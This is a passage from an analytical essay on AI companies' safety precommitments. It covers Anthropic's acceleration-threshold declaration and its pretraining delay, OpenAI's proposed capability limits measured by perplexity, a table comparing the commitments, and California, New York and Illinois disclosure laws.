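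Both companies also say their commitments may depend on what competitors do. OpenAI can relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must say so publicly and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. One careless developer could therefore give all three companies a reason to do less, much as the pre-emption model predicts.

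### METR's findings and the missed pause

In the autumn of 2026, METR tested whether Anthropic's research was accelerating in the way the policy was meant to detect. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

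A threshold of two is well inside that range, so a committee could have used these figures to argue either that Anthropic had crossed it or that it had not. Readers could not check the strongest evidence because Anthropic had redacted it. But METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, which a company's own report would not necessarily reveal.

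On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. The threshold covers both expected and observed acceleration. Anthropic based its finding on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Anthropic declared that it had crossed the threshold before it had proof, as a cautious rule should require when evidence is ambiguous. The declaration triggered no automatic pause, so it fits Williams and Freund's argument that a company will admit to crossing a threshold more readily if it doesn't have to stop. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it legal reasons to disclose risks. If a highly capable model is now imminent, the current policy may oblige Anthropic to delay, depending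 on what it knows about its competitors.

### Six weeks, and then 14 days

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next generation of models from November to January, having decided to require better alignment and security first. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving model capabilities to projects that included alignment. Lotz adds that Amodei was willing to extend the delay if necessary.

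January is therefore a checkpoint, but the announcement of the delay does not specify a result that Anthropic must achieve by then. If its security has improved by January but the evidence on alignment is still mixed, the announcement does not specify whether it should begin training or wait.

Some readers doubted that the delay would change much. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and planned to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out from the announcement, but that would not explain why the company moved so many staff.

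Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much difference these measures would make:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for AI research | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it automates nearly all white-collar work |
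| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for a law | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, respectively |

The six-week delay has such a small effect because other research continues and the delay happens only once, whereas a waiting period applies to each new model. The estimate for the 14-day wait assumes that Anthropic keeps using it throughout the period of rapid progress, but so far the company has adopted it only as an experiment. All the figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low.

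A delay can also have benefits beyond the days gained. If Anthropic used the six weeks to prevent the theft of its next model, the benefit could be large even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost as soon as they would have without the delay.

The 14-day wait has an advantage over rules that depend on test results, because nobody has to agree on what a test shows before the wait begins. Its weakness is that it ends after 14 days even if researchers have found something worrying and need more time. Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier.

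Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would require an agreement with China. Amodei puts more weight on careful engineering and domestic rules. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. The promise includes no test, date or outside judge, so it depends entirely on what the company's leaders believe.

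*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports a separate pause on general release. That pause does have a condition for ending, but Anthropic again judges how much the filters against misuse must improve.

### A proposed limit and how to measure it

On the day Amodei's essay was published, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, 2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

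OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. As a model reads, it gives a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. If it gave the *n* words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*).

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. If it improved to one in ten, its perplexity would fall to 10. Measuring perplexity takes little compute and does not require designing a test for each danger.

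Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This training rewards a model for completing tasks. It can make the model much better at long projects without making it better at predicting text, so a company at the limit could keep making its model more capable without breaking the rule.

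*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal to block models that reach "certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety. It would still be difficult to decide when a model has crossed one. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. That would be easier to measure than a model's abilities, but researchers could still find ways to do more with the same computing power.

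### The commitments compared

The table applies the five parts of a precommitment to the main promises and proposals. "Default" means what happens if the evidence is unclear.

| Commitment | Trigger | Default | Deadline | Decider | Price of override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's original pause promise | A dangerous capability without matching safeguards | Add safeguards or stop | Before the next level | Anthropic | Public criticism, with an exception for competitors' conduct |
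| Anthropic's current policy | A clear lead, or careful competitors | Continue | Reports every 3–6 months | Usually the chief executive and one officer | Public explanation |
| OpenAI's framework | "High" or "Critical" capability | Judged case by case | Before release, or during development | OpenAI's leaders, whom a board committee can overrule | Public explanation if it relaxes the rules because of a competitor |
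| Google DeepMind's framework | An early-warning alert | Judged case by case | Before release | An internal body | Not fixed |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | None, since no incident prompted it | Not stated | January 2027 | Anthropic | Public criticism |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Each model that advances the frontier | The wait ends | 14 days | Anthropic | Little, since it is an experiment |
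| OpenAI's proposed limits | A set level of capability | Stop | Not set | Not set | Not set |

Under every commitment adopted so far, the company applies the rule to itself. In the experiments on executives and students, such rules were usually the easiest to bend. A promise with a demanding trigger can also be easy to withdraw. The original pause promise had the strictest default, but Anthropic changed it through its normal procedure, in which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them.

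### What state law requires

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to disclose information, and Illinois will also require audits. None of the three states makes a developer stop training or withhold a model because its tests are inconclusive:

- **California.** SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers.
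- **New York.** The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.
- **Illinois.** SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that large developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028.

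California's law allows the state to fine a developer that doesn't follow its own published framework. A developer that included a firm stopping rule in its framework would therefore have a legal reason to obey it, but the risk of a fine may also discourage developers from including one. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, so promises that appear only in its Responsible Scaling Policy may not be enforceable through these fines.

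The fines are also small for a large company. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes.
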